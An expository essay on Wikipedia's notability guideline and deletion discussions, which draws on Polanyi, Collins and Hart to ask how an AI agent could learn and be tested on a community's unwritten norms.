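# AI agents and the unwritten norms of notability on Wikipedia

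## What notability means on Wikipedia and how articles are deleted

Notability is the test editors of the English-language Wikipedia use to decide whether a subject may have its own article. Volunteers write and govern the encyclopedia, and they have worked out what belongs in it partly through written rules and partly through hundreds of thousands of public arguments over individual articles. Some of their judgment has never been written into the rules. Notability is therefore a good case for asking whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions over several steps, such as searching for sources, editing or commenting) could learn a community's unwritten standards.

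Notability has a narrower meaning on Wikipedia than in ordinary speech. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, it depends on evidence that people unconnected with the subject have already published something about it. Fame, importance and popularity may help but are not decisive. An obscure bridge may qualify if two good histories cover it, while a video channel with a million followers but no press coverage may not.

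### The general notability guideline

The central rule is the general notability guideline. Editors presume that a topic merits its own article if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the ...". The guideline explains each of these terms.

Coverage is *significant* when it treats the topic directly and in enough detail that an editor can write from it without original research (Wikipedia's name for facts or conclusions that no published source contains). The topic need not be the source's main subject. In the guideline's examples, Robert Sobel's book-length history of IBM is plainly significant coverage of IBM, while a newspaper article on Bill Clinton that mentions his high-school jazz band, Three Blind Mice, is plainly trivial coverage of the band. Most sources fall between these extremes. Editors disagree about how much detail is enough, according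 to Wikipedia's essay on significant coverage, and the guideline has no technical definition.

A *reliable* source is one with editorial integrity, in any medium or language. An *independent* source does not come from the subject or anyone affiliated with it, which rules out press releases, advertising, autobiographies and the subject's own website. Sources should also be *secondary*, meaning they report on or analyse original material rather than simply supply it. The rule sets no fixed number of sources, but editors generally expect more than one. They count several pieces by the same author, or one story reprinted in several newspapers, as a single source.

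Under the rule, a subject with good coverage is only *presumed* to merit an article, and editors may still overturn that presumption after a fuller discussion. They may decide, for instance, that readers would learn more from a section in a broader article.

Each source must pass every part of the test to count toward notability. Wikipedia's notability quiz illustrates this with a draft about a company called Acme. A *New York Times* article is reliable, independent and secondary, but gives Acme only one sentence. A profile on a Forbes blog is detailed, but companies sponsor most such posts or supply the marketing material behind them. A review on a technology blog is also detailed, but the blogger published it without an editor and may have had a sponsor. None of these sources counts, so the draft fails despite having several footnotes.

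Editors justify the requirements by the problems they prevent. Without in-depth coverage of a subject, there is only enough material for half a paragraph. Unreliable sources introduce gossip and hoaxes, sources close to the subject turn an article into an advertisement, and relying on a single author limits it to one point of view.

Notability is a property of a subject, not of the article about it, and depends on which sources exist, even if nobody has cited them yet. A badly written article with no footnotes may therefore concern a notable subject, while better writing cannot make a subject notable if nobody outside Wikipedia has written about it. Editors have to search for sources to judge notability, and even a failed search leaves open the possibility that sources exist in a library or in another language. Once someone has challenged an article, though, merely asserting that sources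 must exist seldom persuades anybody. A brief burst of news coverage may not be enough either, and the guideline describes Wikipedia as "a lagging indicator of notability".

Some fields have their own subject-specific notability guidelines. The one for people, for example, describes a suitable subject as someone "worthy of notice" and treats fame as secondary. Most of these guidelines list checkable facts about a subject that make it likely that good sources exist. The guideline for organisations and companies is especially strict about what counts as significant coverage, and those for academics and for geographic features work on different principles from the general rule. A topic can qualify under either the general rule or a subject-specific guideline, but it is then only presumed notable, and editors may still delete the article if they do not find adequate sources.

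### Policies, guidelines and essays

These pages differ in rank. Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines defines a policy as a widely accepted standard that all users should normally follow. A guideline is a set of best practices supported by consensus, though occasional exceptions may apply. An essay is the advice or opinion of one or more editors and needs no approval. Notability is a guideline. The bans on original research and unverifiable claims are policies, as is "What Wikipedia is not", which excludes content such as dictionary entries and routine news.

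A Wikipedia page's rank as a policy, guideline, or essay is an imperfect guide to its influence. According to Wikipedia's page on the difference between the three, a policy may reflect ordinary practice no better than a guideline does, because editors who watch over a policy's text sometimes resist updating it to match what the wider community already does. Some of the most widely supported advice is in explanatory essays, such as the "snowball clause", which editors invoke to end a discussion early when its result is not in doubt.

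Wikipedia's policy on policies states, "The actual policies and guidelines are behaviors practiced by most editors." New policies mostly record what experienced editors already do. On this view, a rule page describes those behaviors and can be incomplete or out of date, so someone who has learned the page perfectly may still not know what editors do.

### Routes to deletion

Deleting an article removes it and all its earlier versions from public view. Only administrators, who are editors the community has given extra technical powers, can do this. Apart from copyright violations, which have their own procedure, an article can be deleted in three main ways.

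*Speedy deletion* needs no discussion. Wikipedia's deletion policy reserves it for pages so obviously unsuitable that they would have no chance of surviving one, such as vandalism or patent nonsense. Anyone can request it, and an administrator can delete the page on sight. Editors have kept the criteria narrow on purpose. *Speedy deletion expanded* (2005), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, reported that editors voting on wider criteria generally rejected the proposals that left more to interpretation. The proposal for obvious vanity articles drew 44% support, and the one for dictionary definitions drew 33%. A later criterion covers certain articles that do not assert that their subject is significant, which is a much easier test to apply than notability.

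*Proposed deletion* is for cases where nobody is expected to object. An editor places a notice on the article, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within seven days. Any editor can stop the process by removing the notice, and nobody may propose the article for deletion this way again. A stricter version applies to biographies of living people that have no sources, where the notice must stay until someone adds a reliable source.

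Everything else goes to *Articles for deletion* (AfD), the public forum where editors debate each article for about a week. Because the quick routes handle the obvious cases, AfD gets the ones people disagree about, or might. Its page listed 87 discussions for 28 May 2026 and 93 for the following day.

### One discussion from nomination to review

Before nominating an article for deletion, an editor who doubts its subject's notability should check whether ordinary editing or a merger with another article would solve the problem. The editor should then look for sources, at minimum by searching Google, Google Books and Google News, as well as Google Scholar for academic subjects. The nomination itself is a short statement, usually under 150 words, explaining why the article should be deleted and, ideally, what the search found. One example from Wikipedia's deletion discussions (2025) is the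 nomination of "Inner alignment", an article about a concept from AI safety. The nominator observed that the article cited two internet forums and some blog posts, reported that a web search had found only primary sources, and recommended deletion because it lacked reliable secondary sources.

Other editors then reply over at least seven days. Anyone may take part, including the article's author and people without an account. A reply normally starts with a recommendation in bold, followed by a reason. The most common recommendations are "keep" and "delete". "Merge" means moving some or all of the content into another article, "redirect" means replacing the page with a pointer to another one, and "draftify" means moving it back to a workspace for unfinished articles. Editors often call these recommendations "!votes", using the programming symbol for "not", as a reminder that they aren't supposed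 to be counted.

Editors tend to give terse reasons. They link to rule pages through capitalised shortcuts such as WP:NOT, for "What Wikipedia is not", and regulars use stock phrases that Wikipedia's guide to deletion explains for outsiders. "Per nom" signals agreement with the nominator. "Fancruft" is trivia that only devoted fans would want. TOOSOON means that the subject is not yet notable but may become so, and TNT means that the text is so bad that editors should delete it and start again, even if the topic is notable. Those last two shortcuts lead to essays but look the same as shortcuts to policies, so a newcomer cannot tell from the shortcut alone how much weight an experienced reader will give it.

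The weight of the arguments is supposed to decide a deletion discussion. According to Wikipedia's page on arguments to make in deletion discussions, one editor with a good argument from policy can prevail over ten who give none. A companion essay, Wikipedia's page on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions, lists kinds of reasons that carry little weight, including anecdotes and points that don't address the grounds for deletion.

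*Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) quotes from the debate over an article called "Missed Call". The nominator cited WP:NOT, described the page as "essentially social commentary" and complained that its major claims had no references. One editor wrote, "Delete. Just a junk article, not notable." Another, who had just added links to the article, voted to keep it, argued that missed calls were a business and revenue problem as well as a social habit, and asked the others to look again. Ten people took part, with eight votes and thirteen further comments, and an administrator closed the discussion as "keep". The editor who voted to delete named the right test but gave no evidence that the article failed it. The editor who voted to keep did not mention notability in the quoted lines, but answered the nominator's complaint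 with evidence and changed the page that the others were judging.

A closer, usually an administrator, ends the discussion and must not have taken part in it. The closer reads the article and the arguments and decides whether there is rough consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. If too few people have commented, the closer can relist the case for another round of discussion. If editors have debated the case without reaching rough consensus, the result is "no consensus" and the article stays by default.

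Spartaz's *Closing AFDs*, an editor's advice to administrators, says the closer of a deletion discussion should act in a "semi-judicial" way, weighing each argument against policy and keeping personal preference out. Editors call a closing a "supervote" when it reflects the closer's own preference and not the discussion, according to Wikipedia's essay on supervotes. In *Who Decides What Stays and Why*, a study of the Chinese-language edition, Gao and Ji (2026) point out that under a similar procedure the same comments can lead to different outcomes under different administrators. Mayfield and Black report that administrators on English Wikipedia rarely go against the majority. These administrators may still be weighing arguments, since the better argument may also win most of the votes, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they are doing that or just counting votes.

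An editor who objects to a closing should raise it with the closer and can then appeal to deletion review. Participants vote to endorse the decision, overturn it or send the article back for a new discussion. The review is for correcting errors of process, and according to Wikipedia's deletion review page, participants should not reargue the content. Anyone may also write a new article that meets the objections to a deleted one, or renominate a surviving article after a reasonable wait. Editors keep old discussions to consult as "non-binding precedent".

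### Inclusionists and deletionists

Editors who tend to favour keeping articles are called inclusionists, and those who tend to favour deleting them are called deletionists. The strength of these leanings varies in editors' voting records, and nobody has to join a side.

Inclusionists argue that an online encyclopedia, unlike a printed one, has no shortage of space, so an article on a minor subject takes nothing from the others and may be what some reader is looking for. In the extreme version that Mayfield and Black describe, any potentially valuable information belongs if someone can verify it independently. A more moderate version concerns the burden of proof. The editor Randy Kryn argues in *Rule of thumb* that when experienced editors make valid points in a well-attended discussion, "even the slightest shadow of Keep" should save the article, because readers will probably find the same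 value in it that those editors did.

Deletionists want higher standards and believe that selection is part of what makes a work an encyclopedia. They argue that weak articles attract promotion and trivia, and take up the time of volunteers, who have to check and maintain every page that stays. Volunteer time is in short supply. In mid-2025 WikiProject Notability, a group of editors who work through doubtful cases, counted 56,427 articles waiting for someone to establish whether their subjects were notable, in a backlog that stretched over 198 months.

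The cases that newspapers report mostly favour the inclusionists. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) recounts that when Donna Strickland won a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, she had no article, although her two fellow laureates had had articles since 2005. Editors had drafted one but never published it because they did not consider her notable enough. Administrators deleted the biography of the nuclear scientist Clarice Phelps three times, and it was later restored each time. A deletionist can reply that Wikipedia is designed to follow the attention of other publications, so if they neglected Strickland, the fault began with them. That reply defends the rule, but it does not help a reader who looked for Strickland and found no article.

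The dispute has lasted partly because both camps can argue from the same guideline. They can agree that a subject needs significant coverage but disagree over whether three paragraphs in a regional newspaper are enough, and the outcome of one deletion discussion never settles the question for the next. Their mistakes are also hard to compare, because nobody records what readers lose when an article is missing, while volunteers immediately notice the time they spend on a bad one. The editor Joe Decker, who wrote a guide for newcomers (Decker, in *IsThisNotable*), warns that the one-sentence rule looks simple but that nearly every word in it "has unseen implications and connotations".

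An agent can read every one of these pages, the essays included. What is left for it to learn?

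## What would count as learning an unwritten norm

An agent that has read the rule pages still has to apply them to particular articles. Experienced editors do this every day but often cannot explain how, a kind of competence that philosophers and sociologists call *tacit knowledge*. Legal theorists have a related dispute over whether knowing the law is anything more than knowing what the courts will decide. Together, these writers provide most of what is needed to distinguish an agent that has learned a norm from one that has only learned to predict decisions.

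### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can keep their balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, extended the point from bodily skills to judgment. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't use the list until they have practised at the bedside.

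Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A doctor attends to the disease while relying on many small signs, and loses sight of the whole when attending to one sign alone. Some signs are too slight for anyone to notice separately. In one experiment he cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated a shock when they saw those syllables, yet picked out the wrong ones when asked to identify them. A person can therefore judge well and be sincerely mistaken about the grounds, so the reasons editors write down may mislead anyone trying to learn notability from them.

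Instruction helps only up to a point, because a teacher relies on the pupil to work out what is left unsaid. In Polanyi's view, a pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell them.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argued that Polanyi's term covered three different things:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unsaid for practical reasons, and people could describe it if someone made the effort. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that a learner needs to be told.
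- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge is held by a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins illustrates collective tacit knowledge with a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move belong to the group.

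Much of notability judgment is relational, and almost none of it is somatic. For example, a newcomer may not know to distrust a Forbes blog until someone points it out, as the notability quiz does. An agent can learn this kind of knowledge from its instructions once an editor notices that it is missing and adds it.

Editors' sense of how much coverage is enough seems collective. An editor could propose a figure, say 300 words per source, but it would become the norm only if other editors accepted it, and they would soon find a 250-word obituary that they wanted to count. A cyclist who misjudges their balance falls off whatever other cyclists think, but an editor's sense of "significant" can be checked only against other editors' judgment, and it goes out of date when that judgment changes.

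Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. A newcomer puzzled by a deletion may not know whether other editors relied on a fact nobody mentioned or on a shared sense of proportion.

Collins is doubtful about machines for two reasons. The first is that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though Collins allows that some future genius might. This is an obstacle to writing the norm down, but less clearly to learning it from examples, since human members also learn it without anyone spelling it out. The second is that machines can do things but should not count as *knowing* them, because they do not share our social life. Even if we accept that restriction on the word, we can still ask how closely a machine's judgments match those of members.

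### Why a better rulebook would not be enough

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a general reason why no rulebook can eliminate the need for judgment. In his example, a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer a second rule to explain the first, but the pupil may misapply that one too. Since no rule can determine how it is applied, people who follow a rule in the same way do so because they share training and a practice.

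Collins's work started from an idea of Wittgenstein's, but *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) argues that he misunderstood Wittgenstein on rules. It says Collins blurs the difference between a process and somebody's knowledge of it. This difference matters for notability too, because a formula that reproduced every deletion decision would describe what editors do without necessarily capturing what they know.

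The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or an electric toy car is one. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. It arises partly because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. They put quiet ahead of motorists' convenience when they banned cars, but they have not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy. Whoever decides the toy-car case makes that choice, which makes the rule a little more definite.

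"Significant coverage" has the same structure. The guideline's IBM and jazz-band examples are clear cases. For some subjects in between, editors have not yet decided whether the coverage is significant, so there is no existing answer for an agent to discover.

It can be hard to tell which features of an example matter. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch how it is done. The son has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how slowly he moved or where he put the hat. He can do this because he already has some sense of what adults care about. A model trained on old deletion discussions has the same problem with every case, since any feature of the article might have been the one that mattered.

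### Is a norm a forecast or a reason?

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, someone indifferent to ethics who wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man does not care whether a ruling follows from sound principles. His lawyer ignores every fact that would not change the ruling, such as the white hat his client wore when making a contract. Holmes thought lawyers had enough material to work from, because a single generation's court reports restate nearly the whole of the law and could be used to rebuild it if everything earlier had burned.

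A publicist who wants to know whether a client's Wikipedia article will survive, but does not care why, is like Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who wants only to predict what the courts will do. An accurate forecast would give the publicist everything they need, and it could be based on the archive of closed deletion discussions, just as a legal forecast is based on court reports.

In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of his book, Hart observes that a judge treats a rule as a guide and the breach of it as the reason for punishing. A spectator might take the same rule as a forecast that judges will punish people who break it, but that forecast doesn't help a judge who is trying to decide. *SCOTUS Mind-reading Part 2* (2016), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, argues that it would be circular for a judge to forecast her own vote. On this view Holmes was only partly right, because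 forecasts are useful to a tax lawyer advising a client but not to the court that hears the case.

Hart develops the argument with a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player who calls out the score is still applying the rule, not predicting what the scorer will say. If the scorer disagrees, the player's statement has no effect on the result, but it would be absurd to call it a failed prediction. The scorer can also be wrong, because there is a rule to misapply. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, this would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

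Deletion discussions fit this picture well. An editor who writes "keep" is applying the notability rule, not predicting what the closer will decide. When editors complain of a supervote, they are accusing the closer of playing scorer's discretion. But while Hart's scorer and players all judge the same game, Wikipedia's editors judge the subject and its sources, and the closer judges the editors' discussion. A program that forecasts closings from discussions is therefore modelling how administrators read arguments, and may never need to assess whether the subject is notable.

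Defenders of prediction have a good reply, which is that their theory is about patterns of official behaviour, not single decisions. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, makes this point in discussing the legal realist Karl Llewellyn. Defenders therefore need not say that a judge forecasts her own vote. On this reading, the theory looks much like Hart's own, in which a judge who calls the US Constitution law takes for granted a practice among officials. An editor can likewise ask what Wikipedians generally do with local ferry companies and treat the answer as a reason. Wikipedia's policy on policies supports that editor, since it says the actual rules are what most editors practise.

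Officials sometimes make predictions too. *Predicting, Up and Down*, which draws on a survey of nearly 200 sitting US judges, gives the example of a lower court that anticipated a shift in a higher court's thinking. Hart conceded that where a rule is open-textured, a guarded prediction is often the only useful answer.

According to Green (2014), in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, the remaining disagreement between Hart and prediction theorists is about the *internal point of view*, Hart's term for the attitude of people who accept a rule as their standard. Hart held that law cannot exist unless officials take this attitude. Prediction theorists deny this, and Green considers their denial an important challenge to theories like Hart's.

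On Wikipedia, though, Hart's side has a practical advantage, because forecasting what other editors will do works only while enough of them are judging the sources themselves. If all ten people in a discussion voted by guessing what the other nine would say, nobody would have looked at the sources. A forecast is useful to an outsider such as the publicist, but an agent that takes part in the discussion has to contribute something the others can use.

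### Four tests

These arguments suggest four things to ask of an agent:

1. **Predicting outcomes.** Can it forecast what the closer will decide?
2. **Judging a fresh article.** Can it reach the verdict that experienced members would reach, before anyone has argued about the article?
3. **Giving acceptable reasons.** Can it support its verdict with grounds that members accept as good ones?
4. **Tracking disagreement and change.** Does it know where members are divided, and does it keep up when the norm moves?

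A system can pass the first test and fail the second. An invented program called Tally, for example, reads a deletion discussion, counts the recommendations and outputs the most common one. If closers side with the majority in 90 of 100 discussions, Tally is right 90 times. But for a new two-line article about a stone bridge, with no footnotes and no comments, Tally has nothing to count and can only fall back on the most common outcome. If 60 of the 100 discussions ended in deletion, always answering "delete" would be right for those 60, but Tally would also give that answer for a new article about IBM.

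Suppose the programmers retrain Tally on the articles themselves. It learns that editors usually delete short articles without footnotes, and now gets 75 right, but it still rejects the bridge. An experienced editor would search, find the bridge in two good county histories and keep the article, because sources count even if the article doesn't cite them. The retrained Tally has learned what deleted articles tend to look like. To distinguish this from learning the norm, a tester needs cases where an article's appearance and the available sources suggest different decisions, such as a shabby page about a well-documented bridge and a polished one about a company known only from its press releases. The agent also has to be able to search for sources, as a human editor would.

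An agent that judges exactly as good editors do will mispredict the outcome of some deletion discussions, because some are closed mistakenly, perhaps after only three people took part and none of them checked a library. When the agent and the closer disagree, a tester can't tell from the result alone which of them misjudged the subject, and would need independent verdicts from several experienced editors.

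Requiring an agent's stated reasons to be the complete cause of its verdict would be too strict, since Polanyi's evidence suggests that people often fail that standard. Hart's standard is easier to apply. A chess player who moves a piece without thinking about the rules is still following them if they would justify the move by the rules when challenged, and would criticise other players for breaking them. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), lists the signs that someone accepts a rule in Hart's sense: they conform to it, criticise those who do not, treat such criticism as legitimate and use words like "ought" and "wrong". They need not think the rule is morally right; a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. So an agent could show these signs without caring about encyclopedias.

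But the vocabulary is easy to imitate, and Hart admits that a judge could decide on a hunch and pick a suitable rule afterwards. A tester can check whether an agent is doing this by changing the fact its stated reason depends on. If the agent recommends deletion because the only detailed source is a press release, the tester can replace the press release with several independent magazine profiles and see whether the recommendation changes. An agent that passes may still be only a well-informed observer. Shapiro points out that Hart studied law from the outside, describing the attitudes of people who accept its rules.

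The last test, which follows from open texture, is whether an agent can report how divided experienced editors would be. If they would split six to four over an article, an agent that is certain the article should stay has misread the norm, even if the closer keeps it. Running this test requires knowing how individual editors judged the article, because the final result doesn't show their disagreement.

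Norms also change, and an agent trained on closed discussions learns the norm that applied when those discussions took place. Holmes thought a slight change in "the habit of the public mind" could reopen much of the law. A fair test would therefore use discussions from after the training period, ideally from a time when editors were changing their minds. Even then, it is hard to say how quickly an agent should adapt. In Hart's game, a few bad rulings leave the rules as they were, but if bad rulings become frequent and the players accept them, the game has changed. Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings that takes. An agent that adjusts to every odd closing will learn mistakes as rules, while one that waits too long will keep applying a standard that editors have dropped.

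## Where deletion practice departs from the written guidelines

Secondary schools are the clearest case of a standard that editors applied for years, never made into a guideline, and later dropped. Editors kept nearly every article on a secondary school once someone had shown that the school existed, even though the written rules required schools, like most other subjects, to meet the general notability guideline.

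### Secondary schools

Editors recorded this habit in the Wikipedia essay *Articles for deletion/Common outcomes*, which summarises how AfD discussions usually end for subjects that come up often. According to its entry on schools at the start of 2017, articles on accredited high schools were usually kept unless "zero independent sources can be found to prove that the institution actually exists".

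Proof of existence is much easier to find than significant coverage. The editor TonyBallioni pointed out that a web search for a school in South Asia may turn up only a government page, perhaps from an election agency that uses the building as a polling station. Such a page would satisfy the custom but contain nothing an editor could use to write an article.

The custom began to fail when several discussions about schools ended in deletion or without consensus. The closing summaries of two of them, on Eden English School Btl and Bal Vikash Secondary School, recommended a request for comment, a formal discussion open to the whole community. Cordless Larry opened one on 8 January 2017 at *Village pump (policy)*, a central forum for debating Wikipedia's rules. The question was whether secondary schools should be presumed notable if reliable, independent sources verified that they existed.

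Supporters argued that good sources often existed but were hard to find. Newspapers in poorer countries may have no website, and most AfD participants are Western and read English, so supporters said a strict rule would delete articles on schools in India while keeping those on equivalent schools in Ohio. The editor Sandstein replied that most schools, wherever they are, get only routine local coverage, and that editors should remove the bias by deleting articles on non-notable Western schools too.

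Another opponent, Jbhunley, feared that commercial schools would use Wikipedia for promotion, and objected specifically to writing the custom down. Jbhunley argued that editors could make exceptions to a low bar set in an essay, but would lose that freedom if the community formally endorsed it. Some norms may stay unwritten because editors prefer not to formalize them.

The closers published their decision on 23 February 2017. The two sides were about equal in number. The closers dismissed supporters' claims that schools matter to their communities, that Wikipedia had always kept them and that school articles attract new editors. But they accepted that sources for schools are unusually hard to find, and called the argument about bias "very strong". They judged that the community was "leaning towards rejecting" the presumption but had not reached a rough consensus, so the proposal failed.

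Keeping articles about schools was already the practice, but the request for comment presented it as a proposal, so the lack of consensus counted against it. In an ordinary deletion discussion, a lack of consensus means the article is kept.

The closers also wrote that citing the common outcomes essay amounted to arguing that "We should keep this school because we always keep schools", which is circular. The essay could still describe what usually happened, but they discouraged editors from using it as a reason and told future closers that they could discount votes that relied on it. They added that editors should search more deeply than usual, including in some local print media, before deleting an article on a school. If that search finds nothing, the article should be deleted.

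Wikipedia's common outcomes essay now reflects this decision, and secondary schools no longer count as notable just because they exist. But they still get special treatment. The closers observed that editors would have quickly dismissed the same question about artists. The instruction to search local print media comes from a closing statement, so an agent that had read only the general notability guideline would miss it.

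It is less certain how much editors' behaviour changed. TonyBallioni had predicted that whatever the community decided, editors would continue to keep schools in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States by treating local coverage as sufficient. *WikiProject Schools/Article advice* tells editors to start an article only when it already shows significant coverage, but acknowledges that some still cite the outcomes essay to save schools that do not seem to qualify. In *Understanding SCHOOLOUTCOMES*, Herostratus defends linking to the essay as shorthand for what usually happens, without taking a position on what should happen. The closers, however, had objected to editors using the custom as a reason for a decision, rather than to predict one.

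### Athletes

The sports guideline used to list achievements that made an athlete presumptively notable, often just an appearance at a certain level of competition. Schneider, Passant and Decker, in *Deletion Discussions in Wikipedia* (2012), describe how this worked for two baseball players, Melqui Torres and Heath Totten. In each case the nominator called the player non-notable, and the first reply gave evidence that he met the baseball criteria. Two editors quickly agreed about Torres, and that settled the matter. The discussion of Totten was nearly twice as long because editors began to argue about the criteria themselves, and nearly half of it was about changing them. One editor said the Olympics counted as "major" and the Caribbean Series did not, and another thought the rule needed "tweaking".

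Editors came to want more from footballers than the written criteria required. Wikipedia's common outcomes essay records a consensus that a footballer who has played only a little in a fully professional league, and who "comprehensively" fails the general notability guideline, is not notable. The wording suggests that this consensus arose while an appearance in such a league was still supposed to be enough. In 2022, after a request for comment on sports, editors removed the criteria based only on taking part, and athletes now have to meet the general guideline. The sports guideline only helps editors judge whether an athlete is likely to meet it.

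Since a request for comment in 2021, radio and television stations have also had to meet the general guideline, and editors usually delete articles on stations that lack significant coverage, even licensed ones. In all three fields, the community moved from a shortcut towards asking for sources, but editors were more lenient than the guideline with schools and stricter than the sports criteria with footballers.

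### The common outcomes page

"Unwritten norm" is a slightly awkward term for the schools custom, since anyone could read about it in the outcomes essay. But the custom lacked authority. A notice at the top states that the essay is not a policy or guideline, and the text warns that "We always keep these articles" is a weak argument.

Yet according to the essay, editors who think a usual outcome shouldn't apply should give a reason based on common sense or the guidelines. Editors who follow the custom need no such reason, so in effect it works as a presumption and not just a description of usual outcomes.

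The entries also vary in how firm they are. Editors almost always delete articles on individual classes or lessons. Songs that reached the Top 40 tend to survive, "although not without dissent". The essay's editors admit that outcomes for academics in the middle ranks are hard to predict. None of these entries includes a count, and the essay lists what "some editors believe" are the typical results, so it is useful as testimony about the norm but a poor substitute for data.

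Customs also don't cover every case. Editors usually turn an article on a primary school into a redirect to its school district, or to the high school it feeds. Schneider and colleagues followed a discussion of St. Andrew's Episcopal School in Amarillo, Texas, an independent school with no district or high school to redirect to. Editors therefore had to argue about whether the school itself was notable, and they did not reach a consensus.

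### "Ignore all rules"

One policy permits editors to depart from the others: "If a rule prevents you from improving or maintaining Wikipedia, ignore it." Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger proposed an early version so that newcomers would contribute without worrying about every detail of formatting and policy. In deletion discussions, editors cite the policy, usually as WP:IAR, to argue for an outcome that the ordinary rules seem to forbid. An agent cannot learn from the policy's wording which departures other editors will accept.

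Joyce, Pike and Butler, in *Rules and Roles vs. Consensus* (2013), tested how such citations relate to the results of deletion discussions. They concluded that citing the policy increases an individual editor's influence but "also reinforces bureaucracy", which makes sense if editors cite a licence to break rules as if it were one more rule. According to Mayfield and Black's summary, the study covered 588 discussions, and votes to keep succeeded more often when they cited the policy, but votes to delete did not.

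A companion paper reached the same result. According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the researchers studied 555 discussions from April 2006 to October 2008, combining discussions in which someone had cited the policy with a random sample in which nobody had. Citing the policy was more effective when the other policies involved were complicated or contradicted each other. But when an editor voting to keep cited it together with another policy, deletion became more likely.

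The researchers suggested that these citations show where the written policy serves the community badly, which fits the finding about contradictory policies. It is less clear whether the citations changed any results, since editors may save the argument for articles that others already want to keep. Similarly, editors may cite several policies together when their case is weak, which could explain the finding about combined citations.

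### What editors argue about

Cases like these may be exceptions in a system that otherwise follows its guidelines. To see what ordinary discussions are about, Schneider and colleagues took all 72 that editors had opened or relisted on 29 January 2011. Thirty-seven ended in deletion, four in speedy deletion, 21 in keeping the article, six in a redirect and four without consensus. In a third of the discussions, nobody opposed deletion.

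The researchers first sorted the arguments into ten categories, but the people doing the sorting often disagreed. They then reduced the scheme to four main factors and a catch-all:

- *Notability*: whether the subject is important enough.
- *Sources*: whether reliable sources exist to support the content.
- *Maintenance*: whether the article needs too much work, has a muddled topic or duplicates another article.
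- *Bias*: mainly whether the article is promotional.

Two annotators now agreed well on sources (Cohen's kappa 0.82) and notability (0.75), but much less on the catch-all (0.34). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The four factors covered the arguments in 91% of comments and 69.5% of whole discussions.

In the debates that Schneider and colleagues studied, editors used each of the four factors to argue both for keeping articles and for deleting them. Knowing that a dispute is about sources is therefore not enough to predict whether the article will survive, and the evidence doesn't support their further claim that the four factors can completely decide about 70% of the debates. An agent could learn all four factors and still not know how much coverage is enough.

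Notability was the factor editors raised most often, but it did not always decide the outcome. In one case, an editor argued against applying the notability guidelines "mechanically", because deleting the article on one record would leave a gap in a band's otherwise complete discography. In another, where notability was not the main issue, the closer deleted an article because other articles already covered its subject better. Both editors considered how an article fits with the rest of the encyclopedia, which a test of one subject at a time leaves out.

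Newcomers and experienced editors argued differently, most visibly in the deletion discussion for Emsworth Cricket Club. Of the fifteen participants, all the novices (editors with fewer than 105 earlier edits) wanted to keep the article, and none of the experienced editors did. The novices asked why a team should be excluded for being small when Wikipedia had articles on celebrities and a breed of dog. The experienced editors discussed notability, and the article was eventually removed. Schneider and colleagues point out that experienced editors understand a phrase such as "no reliable sources" as referring to a whole policy and the arguments about how to apply it. In Mayfield and Black's summary of this research, novices used policy ineffectively, but experts relied too heavily on stock phrases.

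Editors also policed which arguments were acceptable. When people discussing the soccer player Bryan Meredith agreed to hold off deleting articles on newly drafted players, the closer deleted the article anyway and told them to propose policies elsewhere. Deletion discussions are not supposed to set rules, although a long run of similar outcomes had set one for schools. Xiao (2016), in *Hidden Gems in the Wikipedia Discussions*, reports that experts often tell other participants how to proceed and flag arguments they consider inappropriate. These corrections are useful for studying the norm because they show editors enforcing it.

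*What influences online deliberation?* (Xiao and Askin, 2014) found that most participants were concerned with notability and credibility, and gave reasons based on established policy. But the outcome also tended to vary with the article's topic and with whether the participants were unanimous. According to Mayfield and Black, research by Xiao's group found that editors were more likely to delete biographies and articles on for-profit companies, and more likely to keep articles on locations and events. Xiao and Askin's results also suggested a shift in decisions that nothing in the notability guideline explains, around the time Wikipedia blacked out its site to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act, a proposed US law.

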